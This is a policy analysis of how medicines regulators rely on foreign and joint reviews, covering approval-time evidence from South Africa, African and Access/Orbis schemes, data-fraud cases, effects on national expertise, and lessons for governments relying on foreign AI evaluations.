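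The best figures on the first two come from *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, which followed 241 new drugs that the FDA or EMA approved between 2014 and 2018. It tracked when companies applied in the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan, up to the end of 2022. Median review times ranged only from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months at EMA. The median delay between a company's first application anywhere and its local one ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia, though the Australian figure is less certain because almost half the application dates were missing. In Japan, companies had applied for only 119 of the 241 drugs.

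Companies applied about six months earlier for drugs with a moderate or high added benefit, and earlier in larger markets. A regulator can't shorten the delay before companies apply by reviewing applications faster, although a simpler procedure might persuade a company to apply sooner.

Poorer countries have waited much longer. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* examined 205 products that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012. The last of 20 sub-Saharan countries typically registered a product four to seven years after the first application for it anywhere. Most of today's reliance schemes did not exist then, so these delays are a useful baseline.

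None of the studies of reliance described below measures the third wait, from approval to supply, which can matter a great deal. Canada had reviewed nearly 80 cancer drugs or new uses through Project Orbis by the end of 2025, according to *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*, but its public insurers decide separately which drugs to fund.

### South Africa's backlog

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, inherited about 16,000 applications when it opened in 2018. In *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (2023), Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, several of whom work for SAHPRA, compared abridged and full reviews in the project that cleared this backlog between August 2019 and December 2022. The table gives medians in calendar days.

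| What SAHPRA reviewed | Abridged review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Quality data on new medicines | 125 | 284 |
| Clinical data on new medicines | 230 | 329 |
| New medicines, from application to authorisation | 446 | 619 |
| Quality data on generics, with evidence that they match the original | 122 | 272 |

Abridged review cut the total time for a new medicine by 173 days, or 28%. It saved less time on clinical data than on quality data, partly because an advisory committee that met irregularly had to endorse each decision. Much of the saving on quality data came from companies answering questions faster. They took 34 days after an abridged review and 105 after a full one, probably because SAHPRA asked them for less.

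This is better evidence than a comparison of SAHPRA before and after it adopted reliance. Its predecessor took a median of 1,141 days to authorise a medicine in 2017. Compared with that figure, reliance would appear to save 695 days, about four times the 173 that Danks and colleagues found. This calculation is rough because the 2017 figure covers all kinds of application, but full reviews also became much faster in the backlog project, which had more money and staff than usual.

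Other reforms may achieve more than reliance. *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* (Moeti, Litedu and Joubert, 2023) reports that the median time to finish assessing a generic fell from 1,470 days under the old regulator to 501 in the backlog project. In a pilot of risk-based assessment, which matches the depth of review to the risk, the median was 68 days. A pilot may get easier applications and more attention, but a regulator with a backlog should probably try risk-based assessment alongside reliance.

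Only 20–30% of the applications in the backlog project qualified for abridged review, because companies had to supply a reference authority's full report. More than 130 companies gave SAHPRA written permission to request reports directly from foreign authorities, but it received fewer than five. If a quarter of applications each save 173 days, the average saving across all applications is about 43 days, unless reviewers use the time they save to speed up the rest.

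Reliance saved much more time on factory inspections. According to Danks and colleagues, SAHPRA takes about six months to do its own inspection, but only two or three hours to review another authority's findings.

### WHO's procedure and the African joint reviews

Roldão Santos reports that, in each year from 2021 to 2025, medicines already approved by a stringent authority took a median of between 76 and 131 working days to register through WHO's collaborative procedure. These figures include the time companies took to answer questions, which the 90-day target excludes, so they do not show how often regulators met the target. Most regulators estimated that the procedure saved them about 180 days. WHO reports that 38 registrations of diagnostic tests took an average of 71 days.

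The fastest cases may not be typical. Zambia and Zimbabwe approved the HIV drug lenacapavir within 18 working days, but WHO lists only six approvals in 2025 among the 11 African countries that received it through the procedure.

*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) covers 289 products, nearly all generics, that southern African regulators had considered together by October 2019. The median time to a joint recommendation was five months in 2014, nine months in most later years, and 18 months in 2018. By December 2021 the median was 12 months across 333 applications, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*.

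These times leave out any review by individual countries before the joint assessment and the countries' decisions after it, which can be slow. In Mozambique, the authorisation procedure at the end of a national review took more than 180 days, according to *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries*.

In East Africa, assessment time fell from about 24 months to between 8 and 14 for products that went through joint assessment, according to Mashingia and colleagues in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*. The comparison covers 2012 to 2017, and national regulators may have become faster over those years anyway. Joint sessions since 2015 had considered 83 applications and recommended 36. Under the timetable in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community*, the company receives the recommendation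 by day 300 and is expected to apply to individual countries by day 360.

### Access and Orbis

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a London research body that drug companies help to fund, compared medicines that went through the Access Consortium or Project Orbis with other medicines. Skerritt and colleagues report the differences in median days. The Orbis comparison covers only cancer medicines.

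| Regulator | Access: earlier application | Access: shorter review | Orbis: earlier application | Orbis: shorter review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 | 27 | 395 | 23 longer |
| Canada | 272 | 5 | 165 | 77 |
| Singapore | 347 | 86 | 39 | 94 |
| Switzerland | 257 | 102 | 233 | 120 |

The Australian figures show that a faster review can do little by itself. Companies normally applied there roughly 450 days after they applied to the FDA. If the review then took a year, it would have ended about 815 days after the FDA application. Cutting 27 days from the review would have shortened that period by about 3%, and applying 374 days earlier as well would have cut it roughly in half.

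Joint review did not necessarily cause companies to apply earlier. A company that already plans a worldwide launch is more likely to choose Access and might have applied early anyway.

Orbis drugs also normally have to qualify for the FDA's priority review, and *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* cites a study that found they offered greater clinical benefit than other cancer drugs. Regulators tend to review such drugs faster whether or not they are in Orbis. The FDA leads the scheme and has no earlier review to rely on, yet it took 215 days to review Orbis drugs and 240 to review other cancer drugs. At least some of the time saved by other regulators is therefore probably due to the kind of drug rather than to reliance.

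Much of this research also comes from people with a stake in the result, including the Eli Lilly employees who co-wrote the Access and Orbis review. Regulators' own staff co-wrote the South African study and the 2020 ZAZIBONA study with Stuart Walker of CIRS and Sam Salek of the University of Hertfordshire. Walker and Salek also worked with regulators on Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities*, which covers East Africa. These researchers have access to records that outsiders rarely see, and their figures may well be accurate. Still, independent researchers should repeat the comparisons using drugs of similar importance.

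### Whether the decisions are good

These studies measure speed and provide little evidence about whether regulators made the right decisions. In the South African study, Danks and colleagues compared 50 South African labels with those of the reference authority and found that South Africa had not simply copied them. The list of patients who should not take the medicine differed in 37 labels, usually because South Africa had added to it. The advice on fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding differed in 42. The extra warnings may have protected some patients and denied others a useful drug, and nobody has checked which was more common.

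The reference authorities mostly agree with each other. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues from the FDA and EMA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 new medicines between 2014 and 2016. The agencies initially agreed on 91%, and on 98% after reconsidering some applications. They usually disagreed because they drew different conclusions about how well the drug worked or because the companies had sent them different data. EMA often decided later and so had results from additional trials.

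Two agencies can approve the same drug for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through expedited routes and that other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 European approvals, the EMA used the same main trials but differed from the FDA in at least one part of the analysis. Only five of 18 Australian approvals matched the FDA's fully, and those five were no faster than the rest.

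For most drugs, then, a small country would get the same answer from either agency. But the agencies often review the same trials and talk to each other regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments would be.

In a well-known case, the FDA and EMA disagreed about Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. A later analysis of more data suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA considered removing amyloid reasonably likely to help patients. EMA's committee recommended refusal that December because it was not convinced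 that removing amyloid helped patients and was worried about swelling and bleeding in the brain.

The United Arab Emirates approved aducanumab in October 2021, between the two decisions. It may not have relied on the FDA, but any country that did so that autumn had no European opinion for comparison. Such a country could still have learned from the FDA's published files that the agency's statisticians had objected. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. When a foreign approval rests on a substitute measure rather than patients' actual health, a relying authority should find out who disagreed and consider waiting for a second opinion.

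### How one error spreads

Reading a second review does not help if both reviewers believed the same false data. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian generics company, pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and lying to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Among other things, the company had given false dates for its shelf-life tests, some of which it had done on the same day or within a few days instead of months apart.

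The FDA had approved many of Ranbaxy's medicines, and WHO had prequalified some of its HIV drugs. According to an internal company document that the journalist Katherine Eban described in *Fortune*, the fabricated data concerned more than 200 products in over 40 countries. In 2004, WHO inspected a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, found part of the problem, and removed three of the drugs from its list. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, alerted the FDA in 2005, but the agency did not block imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy medicines until September 2008.

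A country that relied on the FDA in those years would have accepted the false data too. But it might well have accepted them after reviewing the dossier itself, because a reviewer who only reads documents can't easily detect a convincing invented figure. The case is therefore a stronger argument for inspecting the original records than for having every country review the dossier again.

When regulators share inspections, a problem found by one can also lead others to correct their decisions. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, a company in Hyderabad that tested generics on volunteers, had falsified heart traces over at least five years. EMA then checked more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that depended on the company's studies. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them across the EU, though countries could keep a medicine on the market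 if patients could not do without it. The other 300 or so had enough evidence from elsewhere. EMA found no sign that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

One inspection thus did what 28 separate reviews of the paperwork might never have done. If the French inspectors had been wrong, their mistake would have spread just as widely, so shared warnings need a quick process for appeal and correction.

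AI institutes are less exposed to invented data because they run many tests themselves, but two institutes that use the same faulty benchmark may reach the same wrong conclusion. At least one of them should therefore use its own tasks.

### What to measure if governments rely on AI evaluations

Time to approval would be a poor measure of how well reliance works for AI. A ministry could get the shortest possible time by accepting every model without reading the evaluation report, and waiting another month for a new model usually does little harm.

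Governments could record these instead:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on decisions | Officials write down their planned decision before reading the report, then their final one | A report that confirms a good plan seems useless |
| Relevance | Compare the version, tools and languages tested with those in use | The developer may not disclose every change |
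| Missed dangers | Count serious failures that the evaluation gave no warning of | Serious failures are rare, and some go unnoticed |
| False alarms | Ask a second evaluator to repeat tests that led to a restriction | The model may have changed since the first test |
| Speed of response | Count the hours from a warning to a restriction | A fast response to a false warning also looks good |

Speed does matter in the last row, because officials are reacting to a possible danger in a system they already use.

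Governments should also count how many of them depend on the same evaluation. If 40 countries use one institute's report, a single missed flaw can affect them all. Governments would need a list of those countries to send a correction, and could then measure how long the last one took to act.

Most of the medicines studies lacked a fair control group, but governments could plan one for AI from the start. They could give full evaluation reports to a random half of the offices that buy AI systems and public summaries to the rest, then compare the failures in each group. If one system in ten has a serious failure in its first year and the full report halves that rate, a study would need about 430 purchased systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

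No small country buys that many, so several would have to pool their results. A single ministry can start with the first measure in the table, which takes an official a few minutes per purchase. If the full reports almost never change a decision, the ministry should ask the institute for different tests.

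## Whether reliance builds national expertise or replaces it

A regulator that stops reviewing every medicine from scratch may use the time it saves to do its other work better, or it may gradually lose the ability to review medicines at all. There is some evidence that assessors learn from working with other authorities. Much less is known about how regulators use the saved time, and whether reliance builds or replaces expertise depends mostly on that.

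### How reliance could build expertise

WHO wants regulators to use the staff time saved by reliance for local work. It also says governments should adopt reliance to gain efficiency and capacity, not to spend less on regulation.

Regulators can also learn from the authorities they rely on. WHO mentions learning through reading a reference authority's reviews, staff exchanges, and twinning, in which two authorities work closely together. Zimbabwe's regulator sends assessors to WHO's prequalification team and to BfArM, one of Germany's medicines regulators, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. Senior assessors mentor junior ones, and the agency checks the effect of the training afterwards.

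Most of the people interviewed for *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* recommended reliance. Eleven of the 12 from regional schemes said their schemes had used other organisations' work, such as guidelines. One participant recalled that the southern African scheme began with WHO's guidelines but adopted its own within a year.

All nine regulators surveyed in *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* said that training through southern Africa's joint reviews had improved their assessors' performance. Only two thought that sharing the work led to faster approvals. Their willingness to criticise the scheme makes their answer about training more credible. But they were judging their own staff, and an independent test of the assessors would be better evidence.

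Training is also of limited use if assessors cannot apply it. *Collaborative training of regulators as an approach for strengthening regulatory systems*, which examines courses run by WHO and the Swiss regulator, found that shortages of money and staff made it harder to apply the training. Confidentiality rules also made it hard to obtain stringent authorities' reports.

### How reliance could hollow out a regulator

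The critics' strongest argument is that an assessor who only reads other people's conclusions may never learn to find a problem in the raw data. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) compared six African regulators at maturity level 3. Five completed a standard questionnaire, and an official collected Egypt's data from its regulator's website. In 2023, Ghana approved 16 medicines with new active substances, all after abridged reviews, while Zimbabwe approved 24 after full reviews and three after abridged ones.

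Ghana's assessors therefore got little practice in judging the evidence on a completely new drug, although they still reviewed many generics in full. Most African assessors are pharmacists, and Owusu-Asante and colleagues point out that new drugs also need people who can judge animal studies. A regulator that never reviews those studies has little reason to hire a toxicologist. Zimbabwe's assessors gained experience from full reviews of new drugs, but its patients waited much longer for them. Those reviews took an average of 33 months from application to approval, while Ghana's abridged reviews took 116 days.

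Reliance could also reduce a regulator's income. Governments provide 70% of the regulator's funding in South Africa, 22% in Ghana and Nigeria, and 12% in Tanzania, and most of the rest comes from application fees. Zimbabwe's regulator is funded entirely by fees. A regulator that gets 86% of its income from application fees would lose about a fifth of its budget if it began reviewing half of its applications by reliance and charged half the usual fee for them.

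Banik and Bjerke (2026), in *India–Africa pharmaceutical cooperation and the future of global health*, found that fees are one reason regulators decline to rely on a neighbour's registration. They held interviews and roundtables with 20 Indian industry leaders and regulators, and interviewed more than 30 people in Malawi, South Africa and Kenya. They found participants through their own contacts and do not say how many mentioned fees. Still, the finding suggests that regulators' fear of losing income may limit reliance before it can do much damage to their budgets. Banik and Bjerke propose that companies keep paying national fees even when the regulator uses someone else's work.

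A parliament might also question why it should fund reviewers when the European Medicines Agency has already done the review. That is plausible, particularly where the government provides most of the regulator's funding, but there seems to be no documented case. *Trust Beyond Borders* warns of a "potential erosion" of poorer regulators' capabilities when reliance runs only one way, but it argues this without measuring the effect.

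The erosion of national expertise would matter most when the reference authority changed its priorities or had no review to offer. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* described in 2011 how new drugs for diseases such as sleeping sickness had strained Africa's reliance on regulators in rich countries. African regulators needed to judge these drugs for their own populations, which would have been hard for a regulator that had given up full reviews.

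### Why more African regulators have reached level 3

The number of national regulators at maturity level 3 in WHO's African Region rose from one in 2018 to eight in 2025, according to Channel Africa's *African Health Ministers adopt new medical regulatory strategy*. Maturity level 3 is WHO's grade for a stable and well-functioning system. Mozambique reached that level in August 2026. Egypt, which WHO counts in another region, brings the continent's total to ten.

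Reliance on foreign reviews probably did not cause most of this growth. Tanzania was the first to reach level 3, in 2018. Five years later it still gave every generic it approved a full review, and did the same for medicines that WHO had already prequalified. Ghana reached level 3 in 2020. The figures for that year in *Needs‐driven talent and competency development for the next generation of regulatory scientists* show how little it relied on others:

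| Country | Dossiers in 2020 | Full review | Joint review | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 958 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| Zimbabwe | 191 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| South Africa, excluding its backlog project | 359 | 55% | 4% | 41% |

Some regulators want proof that another country has approved a medicine even when they do a "full" review, so these reviews are not always independent. But Ghana and Tanzania cannot have saved much time by using foreign assessments. South Africa used them far more, so reliance may have helped more there.

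Investment is a better explanation. WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, called Mozambique's success "the result of sustained investment in regulatory capacity" (allAfrica, *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'*, 2026). *National medicines regulatory authorities financial sustainability in the East African Community* (Ndomondo-Sigonda, Miot and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with officials and budget data from the region's regulators. It reports that the Tanzanian regulator's annual budget rose from $3.4 million in 2011 to $9.4 million in 2015, while the share from industry fees grew from 60% to 86%. Tanzania therefore built up its regulator mostly with money from the companies it regulated.

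A good budget and experience of joint work do not guarantee a level 3 grade, though, which also depends on laws, procedures and laboratories. Uganda's regulator had a larger average budget than Tanzania's in those years, at about $10.7 million. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* reports that the regulator has also supplied assessors for WHO's prequalification sessions and that its inspectors have worked with WHO through a fellowship. Yet Uganda was not among the ten countries at level 3 in August 2026.

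Joint reviews may still have helped. Ndomondo-Sigonda, Miot and colleagues (2021), in *Harmonization of medical products regulation*, tracked six East African regulators on 14 indicators from 2010/11 to 2015/16 and concluded that the regional scheme had improved their capacity. But the study had no comparison group, and several of the researchers worked for the African Union agency that promotes such schemes. The scheme was also a donor-funded pilot (Ndomondo-Sigonda, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020, *A new approach to an old problem*), so the regulators received extra support alongside the joint reviews.

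Sometimes capacity comes first and makes reliance possible. The head of Ethiopia's regulator has said that eight African countries at level 3 have signed agreements to recognise one another's decisions (allAfrica, *Building Ethiopia's Pharmaceutical Future*, 2026). They could do so because each had already reached that level in WHO's assessment.

### Where the saved time and money go

Both sides accept that reliance saves work. They differ over whether the regulator spends the savings on other regulatory work or loses them.

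Suppose a full review takes 200 hours of staff time and an abridged one takes 60. A regulator that switches 100 applications a year to abridged review saves 14,000 hours, roughly the working time of nine people. Those nine could inspect pharmacies, investigate side effects or review more applications, but the finance ministry could also cut their jobs.

Many regulators would probably start with the applications already waiting. Owusu-Asante and colleagues report that new applications in South Africa waited about a year before anyone began to assess them. Reducing that queue would help patients but would not give South Africa more inspectors.

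The rules on fees may matter more than the regulator's intentions. Companies pay for reviews, but usually nobody pays a fee for following up a nurse's report of a suspected side effect. If the regulator charges the same for an abridged review as for a full one, it can spend the money it saves on that follow-up. If the law requires fees to match the cost of each service, the saving goes to the companies instead. Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues favour fees that reflect real costs, which is fair to companies but would remove this source of money. They also cite an earlier study in which nine of 26 sub-Saharan regulators depended on government funding and passed all their fees to the treasury, which leaves the finance ministry to decide what happens to any saving.

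WHO tells regulators to introduce reliance with a funding model that protects their finances and competence. It also suggests measuring whether regulators move resources to areas of higher risk. The studies of African regulators mostly report approval times and staff opinions instead, which cannot show whether reliance builds national expertise or replaces it.

A regulator could test whether reliance builds or replaces its expertise by recording the staff hours and spending for each of its functions, from two years before it expands reliance until three years after. It should also count results, such as how many medicines it sampled from pharmacies and how many serious side effects it investigated. A similar regulator that expanded reliance later would provide a comparison. To check whether assessors were losing their skills, the regulator could give them an old dossier each year and count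 how many of its known faults they found.

African health ministers adopted a ten-year strategy in August 2026 that calls for more joint assessments and more reliance, so this would be a good time to start keeping such records. Until results are available, it would be sensible for agencies to review a few new drugs in full each year, even when a good foreign report exists. This would take some time but would help reviewers maintain their skills.

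### The staff a government needs to use an AI evaluation

Most governments have no AI evaluators or application fees to lose. Relying on a foreign AI evaluation would also save them little work, because they would not otherwise have tested the model themselves. The risk is that a minister will treat the foreign report as a reason never to hire anyone who can interpret it.

*Expanding global access to essential medicines* argues that a regulator which imports medicines already inspected elsewhere needs different skills from one that oversees local factories. The importing regulator has to know how to use other people's reports, and a government that relies on AI evaluations done elsewhere would need people with the same skill.

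The first is to read a test design. Suppose an institute reports that a model failed all 20 attempts to break into a network. An official should know that a model which succeeds one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so the result does not rule out a real danger. She should also ask what tools the model had and whether anyone helped it when it got stuck.

The second is to judge whether the test is relevant to the local service. This requires someone who knows the service well, such as a benefits officer who can see that the test questions left out people without a fixed address. That person does not need to know how to train a model.

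The third is to watch the system after the government starts using it. Somebody has to read samples of its answers, investigate complaints, and have the authority to switch off a function. If nobody does this, a good evaluation at the time of purchase will not help much when the supplier changes the model.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the officials in each country who can do this work. The closest evidence for 2026 is about institutions. Schwab and colleagues found that governments are building capacity to observe AI models, but almost none of their evaluation bodies can act on the findings. Having such a body also does not mean having competent staff. Four in five of all the public bodies they mapped had mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI.

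Established regulators may be better prepared for some parts of this work than others. A bank supervisor already knows how to monitor a bank's suppliers and demand records after a failure, but may never have read an AI evaluation. A government could borrow statisticians from its medicines regulator to read them. They already know how to spot a trial that was too small or measured the wrong thing, and could learn the AI terms fairly quickly.

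A government should be able to fund a small unit even without application fees. If it spends $40 million a year on AI systems, it could set aside 1% of each contract to pay for checking them. That would raise $400,000, enough for about four people in many countries. Unlike a parliament's annual grant, this money would grow with the government's use of AI. But the unit's funding should not depend on any one contract going ahead, because that would give it a reason to approve the purchase.

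### Whether joint tests could train them

Joint tests could teach officials to read an evaluation critically by showing them how much the result depends on the testers' choices. The international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises, and its members said they wanted to learn how to test. There seems to be no published study of whether officials from less experienced countries could evaluate a model better afterwards.

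How much officials learn will depend on the work they do. An official who only translates prompts into Kiswahili does essential work but may learn little about test design. An AI testing exercise could divide the work as southern Africa's joint medicines reviews do. For example, a Kenyan team could design and run the tests of a farming chatbot, and British testers could then repeat some of them and explain any differences in the results.

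Secondments would probably teach more than a short exercise. An official could spend six months at an AI institute, as Zimbabwean assessors do at foreign medicines authorities. The institute might not let a foreigner see unreleased models or classified tests, but she could work on models whose weights are public. Her government might struggle to keep her afterwards, because AI companies pay several times a civil servant's salary. It should send at least two people and require them to teach their colleagues when they return.

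AI methods change quickly, so officials would need to join a new exercise at least once a year. To check whether the training works, organisers could give participants and officials still waiting for a place the same evaluation report with ten planted mistakes, such as a missing model version or a conclusion that the results do not support. The exercise would be worth repeating if, for example, the trained officials found eight mistakes and the others found four. If the trained officials did no better, the organisers should change the training before inviting more countries.
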